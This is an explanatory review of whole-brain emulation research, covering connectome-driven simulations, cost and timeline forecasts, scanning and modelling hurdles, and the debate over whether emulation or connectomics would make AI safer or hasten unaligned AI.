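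In other projects Mineault examined, programmers trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome or used backpropagation to adjust the connectome itself. In those cases, he writes, "the connectome is beside the point". A trained controller can learn to extract what it needs from almost any rich pattern of activity. Brunton's team warned of this when it used a worm's nervous system to make a fly's body walk. Mineault enjoyed the demonstrations and thinks some real science may come of them, but he says that getting an intact connectome to handle every step from sensing to movement is still a research problem.

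*Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) lists what the map leaves to the programmer: how neurons behave, what they sense, which activity counts as an action, and how anything learns. The programmer can accidentally supply the skill through any of these choices, so failed demonstrations are easier to interpret than successful ones. *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn’t Learn* (Downes, 2026) discusses a developer's attempt to teach the connectome Pong, at which it never improved. Downes suggests that fly brains may be incapable of learning the game, but the simulation may have lacked the right learning rule.

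Chess is the easiest game in which to hide the source of a program's skill, because conventional programs already play it far better than people. Yu and colleagues used a fly larva's connectome as a fixed reservoir with trained networks around it. Their most accurate version, which chose the right move 91.7% of the time, also ran a conventional search six moves deep. Such a search can reject a move that loses a piece even if the network recommends it. An attached chess engine would win games whether it was paired with the male fly's connectome, a shuffled copy or a random list of legal moves. Researchers who claim that a connectome can play chess should therefore also report how well the same program plays without it.

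## Could emulation arrive in time to matter, and would it be safer?

Human emulation will probably arrive after other forms of general AI, unless AI progress stalls or governments hold it back for many years. Advanced AI could speed up the work, but researchers would still have to grow neurons, prepare tissue and test the results on animals. Some people want to accelerate emulation anyway, because a copied person might share human values. Others think the attempt would mainly help companies build dangerous AI sooner.

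### Dates for emulation and dates for AI

Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a meeting of about thirty researchers in Oxfordshire. The institute, a non-profit that supports early-stage technology, held it partly because many people had begun to expect AGI sooner. The participants' estimates of how long emulation would take varied widely. Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, while a working group that wanted to include the brain's non-neuronal cells expected a complete model to take 50 years.

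Participants in a May 2024 workshop in Berkeley made more systematic guesses. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, distinguishes "hi-fi" emulation, which starts from a detailed brain map, from "lo-fi" emulation, in which a machine-learning system learns to reproduce recorded brain activity and behaviour. Participants thought a hi-fi human emulation would cost $2–4 billion and require about ten years of research and about five years to build the first one, but they didn't make clear whether these periods overlap. They thought a lo-fi human emulation would cost $1–2 billion and take seven years, and a lo-fi mouse emulation would cost $20 million and take four years.

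| Forecast | Subject | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Rao, lo-fi | Human model learned from recordings | 2031, or 2044 in a working group's longer estimate |
| Rao, hi-fi | First human emulation from a detailed map | 2034–2039 |
| Zador and colleagues | Functional digital twin of a human brain | About 2046 |
| Sandberg | Human emulation, if it ever arrives | 2064 |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach | Transformative AI | 2033 |
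| AI Impacts' latest survey | High-level machine intelligence | 2042 |

Only the workshop's dates place human emulation before the AI Impacts date, and they are weak evidence. Rao calls the estimates "ballpark", and many participants work on these technologies or fund them. At recent zebrafish prices, a human map would also cost thousands of times the hi-fi budget.

Some participants hoped for even cheaper methods. Logan Collins of Washington University suggested in 2023 that one X-ray facility could image a whole human brain in about a year. He assumed that the tissue would be expanded fourfold and imaged with voxels 300 nanometres wide. That corresponds to 75 nanometres at best in the original brain, which is too coarse for the thinnest axons. A scan at 15 nanometres would have 125 times as many voxels and take over a century at the same speed. Collins acknowledged that tracing neurons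 might require longer imaging.

The lo-fi dates are earlier partly because the lo-fi approach doesn't need a complete map. But the result could be a simulation rather than an emulation, even if it matched the recordings.

Funding is also far below what these plans need. The Foresight Institute gives $5 million a year to neurotechnology for safe AI and runs a $1 million prize for lo-fi emulation, according to its *Foresight’s 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025). Even if other funders raised the annual total tenfold, to $50 million, it would take 40 years to provide $2 billion.

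### Scanning a brain

A 2026 memo on emulation and the arrival of advanced AI argues in detail that emulation will come too late. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. The memo treats scanning a brain as a separate problem from learning how the brain's parts function. An AI model mostly wrote the appendices, which contain many of the calculations, so the numbers need checking.

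Scanning is easier to estimate. One form of expansion microscopy took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, a microscope would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would need about 900,000 microscope-years. Other microscopes collect data 56 times faster, but not sharply enough. If engineers could combine that speed with the finer resolution, the total would fall to

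900,000 / 56 ≈ 16,000 microscope-years

So 16,000 microscopes could scan a brain in a year. The memo estimates that their components would cost $1–2 billion and that 1,000 to 2,000 people would have to process the tissue. The labour estimate is consistent, because 1.2 million blocks at 1.5 hours each come to 900 working years, and extra rounds of staining would add more. But the memo's estimate of laboratory space is wrong. A one-millimetre block that expands sixteenfold would be 16 millimetres wide, not 16 centimetres, so the gel would take up a thousandth of the stated volume.

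That mistake makes the project look harder than it is, but the factor of 56 could make it look much easier than it is, because as of September 2025 nobody had achieved both the speed and the resolution in a whole mammalian brain. Manufacturers also make only a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. At that rate, 16,000 would take decades, although manufacturers could expand if someone placed a large enough order.

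### Learning how neurons change

A scan captures one moment. To run the model, researchers also need rules for how neurons respond and change, over very different timescales.

| Timescale | What changes |
|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages and spikes |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | Temporary changes in synaptic strength after use |
| Minutes to hours | Longer-lasting changes in synaptic strength |
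| Days to weeks | Growth and loss of synapses |

According to the memo, the fast rules are probably within reach because neuroscientists have tested equations for them for decades. The slow rules are the main uncertainty. An emulation without them might act normally for seconds or minutes, but it could not form lasting memories, which would make it a poor worker.

Slow changes are also difficult to measure. Researchers can track the size of some synaptic spines in living animals, but they have to destroy the tissue to see its molecules in detail. One proposed workaround is to grow neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in a controlled way, then preserve them and read out their molecular state. Each measurement might cost $30 to $100. A million would cost around $100 million, and a hundred million $5–10 billion, more than the scan. Nobody knows how many measurements are needed, so the total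 is a range of possibilities rather than a forecast.

Researchers could simulate the molecules instead. In one simulation, ten seconds of activity in a single spine took about 2,400 hours of processor time. At that rate, an hour of activity would take 864,000 hours. The simulation included only one of the signalling pathways involved in learning. Better algorithms could reduce the processor time needed, but they can't make living neurons mature much faster.

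The author argues that small molecular errors matter because antidepressants alter emotional responses and benzodiazepines impair memory, while people can lose large amounts of brain tissue and still speak. These examples are a good reason to worry about accuracy, but they don't show that the slow rules are especially sensitive. Benzodiazepines, for example, act quickly, by strengthening inhibition between neurons.

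Some of the relevant signals may also travel outside synapses. Barry Bentley told the 2023 workshop that in *C. elegans*, synapses directly connect only about 1% of the pairs of neurons whose activity is correlated. Some of the other pairs may share an input or influence each other through intermediate neurons, so the figure exaggerates how much a wiring map misses. Modellers would still have to determine which of the remaining correlations come from chemical signals outside synapses.

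### How much AI could speed up the work

AI would help most with tasks that researchers can do on a computer. At the 3.5 hours per neuron reported for the cubic-millimetre human sample, proofreading a human brain would take 300 billion hours. Good enough software could remove nearly all of that work. David Dalrymple, then at Oxford, suggested at the 2023 workshop that AI could also infer missing parameters from images of dead tissue. He wanted to check the results on slices of human brain and on organoids, small clumps of neural tissue grown in a laboratory. At the same workshop, Zanichelli doubted that static maps or recordings from brain implants would allow a faithful reconstruction of a human brain.

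| Task | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Tracing and proofreading | Weeks of chemical preparation, then imaging |
| Learning the rules | Choosing experiments, improving simulations | One to three months for each batch of neurons to mature |
| Testing | Comparing the model with recordings | Scanning at least one mouse first and checking long-term behaviour |

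According to the memo, even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would need at least six months and probably more than a year to produce a brain emulation, with around $10 billion of equipment. Six months looks too optimistic on the memo's own figures. Finishing the scan in three months would take 64,000 microscopes. At the current price of $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost $11 billion to $16 billion, and building them would take additional time. The memo also puts an emulation's top speed at about five times that of a person, so observing it through one year of its life would take about ten weeks.

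If advanced AI comes first, emulation could still matter if governments paused further AI development while researchers built one. Suppose a pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and an emulation takes T months. Finishing Δ months sooner makes a difference only if the pause would have collapsed during those months. The chance of that is roughly

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is highest when h = 1/T, meaning the expected length of the pause equals the time needed to build the emulation. The author guesses that $100 million spent now would save 0.3 of the 12 months needed, which gives a best case of 0.3 / (12 × 2.718), or about 0.9%. The author gives only a 1% chance that the world agrees on such a pause and emulations prove useful. The formula is sound, but the inputs are very uncertain. If early research saved three months, the benefit would be ten times as large.

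### The cost of running an emulation

An emulation would also have to compete with the AI that helped to build it. The memo's central estimate is that an emulation would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, mainly to hold its synapses in memory. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost $40,000 an hour to run.

Extra speed would help, but the time needed for each update limits it. The model updates its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all the GPUs have to finish one update before starting the next. At ten times human speed, each update would have to finish in 10 microseconds, but the neuron calculations alone take about 11. Five times human speed would allow 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for communication, but it would be far slower than Hanson's fastest ems.

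An hour of an emulation's thinking would therefore cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior human employee. If computing costs halved every two years, an emulation would take 11 to 15 years to become as cheap as that employee, and other AI would also get cheaper in that time.

The number of GPUs needed is less certain than these prices suggest. A model that needs 2 petabytes of memory would require 25,000 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, but only about 7,000 with 288 gigabytes each. Engineers might also train a smaller network to imitate the emulation, a technique called distillation. The memo says this could work for the next few seconds of behaviour, but expresses much less confidence that it would preserve how a person's beliefs and memories develop over years.

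### Emulation as a hedge

These comparisons assume that other AI keeps improving. In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Carboncopies, 2024), Koene argues that people should work on emulation in case other AI stops improving.

Koene starts from a 2024 forecast by the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected greater spending, specialised chips and better algorithms to multiply effective computing power about 100,000-fold in four years. Aschenbrenner thought this pace would end by the early 2030s, because the largest computing clusters would cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion and the economy could not support much more. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, it might be a long way off. Koene infers that progress would then depend on new insights, which "may very well have to come from the human brain".

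He prefers whole-brain emulation to neuroscience in general because he thinks intelligence depends on several brain regions working together, using different algorithms. With a working copy of a particular brain, researchers could follow a single thought through all of those regions and test what causes what.

Preparing for a slowdown is reasonable, but new ideas could also come from mathematics or engineering, as most recent ones have. The memo supposes a 20% chance per decade of a neuroscience breakthrough worth five years of AI progress, and calls that generous. At that rate, neuroscience would bring AI forward by an average of one year per decade, and emulation projects would account for only part of the gain.

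Koene wrote that the outcome would be apparent within a few years. Evidence from 2026 shows little sign of a stall. AI Impacts' latest survey again gave an earlier date for high-level machine intelligence, and the RAND review reports rapid growth in the computing used for frontier models. If the weaknesses that Zador and colleagues identify, such as poor physical skills, remain once spending levels off, Koene's argument will be much stronger. Aschenbrenner's period of rapid growth has several years left, so it is too early to say the hedge was unnecessary.

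### The case that emulation would be safer

Many supporters of emulation care more about getting AI with human values than about getting it sooner. Making an AI's goals match what people want is called alignment, and nobody has a reliable way to do it for systems much more capable than people. Foresight Institute describes emulation as a way to make software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". Developers wouldn't have to define kindness or fairness if they could copy someone who was already kind and fair. Emulations might also supervise other AI, or do the research needed to make it safe.

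The 2023 workshop report attaches three conditions to this strategy: AGI is not extremely close, a concerted effort can speed emulation up significantly, and that effort does not create other dangers. Current forecasts make the first two conditions doubtful.

Good values at the start may not last, either. Maria Avramidou, an Oxford researcher, warned the 2024 workshop that natural selection could act on emulations. Suppose one emulation and its copies double every month, while another, more cautious about copying itself, doubles every two months. After a year there would be 4,096 of the first kind and 64 of the second, so whatever values went with rapid copying would dominate. Avramidou thought people could shape the environment to reward cooperation, so an emulation's safety would depend on laws and incentives as well as on whose brain it came from.

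Neuroscience might make AI safer without emulation. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) consider eight proposals and sort most of their possible benefits into three groups: robustness (coping with unexpected situations), specification (getting a system to do what people intend) and assurance (checking that it does). Researchers could, for example, train AI on brain data, try to infer the goals that guide the brain's learning, or use neuroscientists' methods to look inside artificial networks. Mineault and colleagues prefer approaches that improve safety without greatly increasing capability. They expect detailed simulation of the brain to be many years away and very inefficient.

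The evidence for these alternatives is modest. Pixels worked about as well as mouse recordings for training image classifiers. Neuroscience methods have helped researchers inspect artificial networks, but they failed on the microprocessor. Still, partial results from these alternatives could be useful, while most of the hoped-for benefits of emulation require a nearly complete copy of a brain.

Mineault and colleagues also acknowledge that people wage war, hold prejudices and are easy to manipulate. They suggest copying selected features, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, and leaving out the harmful ones. To do this, researchers would have to know which mechanisms produce cooperation and whether those mechanisms work without the rest of the brain. Emulation appealed mainly because its builders wouldn't need this understanding.

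### The case against the research

A copied human could be dangerous even if the original was trustworthy. Small errors in the model might act like a drug and leave the emulation "effectively drunk or insane", as the 2026 memo warns. It would also wake up in circumstances no human has experienced, perhaps with many copies of itself and the ability to edit its own mind. A few heavily enhanced emulations could gain enormous power over everyone else. Testing might catch obvious faults, but it would be much harder to test how an emulation would behave with that much power.

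Another objection, from a 2026 essay, is that the research could be harmful long before anyone completes an emulation. The essay's author thinks a true human emulation would be very valuable, because the emulated person could increase their own intelligence and help prevent an AI catastrophe. But researchers would almost certainly work out some of the brain's learning mechanisms before they could copy a whole person. AI companies could then combine those mechanisms with their own data and computers to build neuromorphic AI without the parts of the brain that produce human values. The author suggests that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would be bad for the world, though these percentages are illustrative, not measured.

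Bostrom had already expected emulation research to produce neuromorphic AI first, and Rao lists faster development of unaligned AGI among the risks of brain-like AI. The essay adds that the early systems might not be very human, because when researchers can't measure part of a brain, they may train the model to perform well without it. This training rewards competence rather than similarity to how a person works. The resulting model might resemble a person for 30 seconds, then behave less like one as its artificial learning rules take effect.

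Secrecy would be a weak safeguard, because the project would need many specialists over many years. Testing on animals first would not solve the problem either. The author fears that someone could take an accurate mouse emulation, enlarge its simulated cortex and train it to do things no mouse can do.

The essay cites the company Flourish as evidence that people are already looking for such mechanisms. According to the author, Flourish has $500 million in funding, and one of its neuroscientists wants to collect brain data at several scales to discover the brain's "core algorithm". This makes Flourish closer to a neuromorphic AI project than to an attempt to copy a particular person's brain. The author says another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding.

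Neuroscience has contributed little to recent machine learning, which gives some reason to doubt that emulation research would speed up AI dangerously. The memo estimates that neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million for emulation would be 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience funding. Together, these figures imply that the money would add 0.21% to a year's AI progress, or less than a day. The essay replies that neuroscience has contributed little because neuroscientists haven't yet worked out how the brain learns, and that an average based on the past would miss the effect of such a breakthrough. Both could be right if most emulation research is harmless and most of the risk comes from a small chance of that breakthrough.

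Critics of the essay also say that AI companies are advancing quickly without help from brain research, so a few leaked ideas would hardly matter. The author replies, persuasively, that emulations could rescue humanity from dangerous AI only if they had an important ability that AI systems lacked, and that this ability would also be valuable to companies building AI. The same argument applies to Koene's hedge, because an insight that restarted stalled AI progress would also restart the danger.

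### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, agrees that a project to create true human emulations would probably do more harm than good. But he thinks connectomics could be among the most useful research for making AI safe, if it concentrates on the right parts of the brain.

Byrnes sees the cortex as a large and fairly uniform learning system. Copying how it learns could speed up AI, but he expects a full connectome, which captures only one moment, to add little to the MICrONS data and the tens of thousands of existing papers on the mouse cortex. He wants instead to understand the "Steering Subsystem", which includes the hypothalamus and contains the circuits for innate drives such as hunger, loneliness and perhaps compassion. It consists of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and he says laboratories characterise about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000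 groups would take 300 years. A connectome wouldn't explain them by itself, but it could help researchers choose which to study first.

He expects this knowledge to help safety more than capability. In reinforcement learning, the reward determines what a system tries to achieve, and a separate algorithm determines how well it succeeds. Developers can build a very capable system without understanding human drives, so they have little reason to study them unless they want AI to care about people.

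The essay's author is less opposed to connectomics than to emulation but still doubts this plan, because a whole-brain project would map the cortex too, and funders have often misjudged which safety research would speed up AI. The author also thinks that values depend on how an intelligent mind reasons about and changes itself. If so, research that avoids the mechanisms of intelligence would be safe partly because it could not explain how such a mind keeps its values.

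They also disagree about how soon AGI will arrive. The essay's author thinks it is more likely than not to be over 20 years away and hopes that treaties and social pressure could delay it further, so anything that shortens the wait would be very harmful. Byrnes thinks AGI probably isn't that far off and doesn't expect a lasting ban on the basic research behind it. He would accept a small risk of speeding up AI for a good chance of learning how to align it, even though he thinks a basic human connectome might not be ready until 2040 or 2050. Starting with only the hypothalamus and nearby regions would avoid mapping the cortex, but the two would still disagree about whether human drives can be understood separately from the intelligence they guide.
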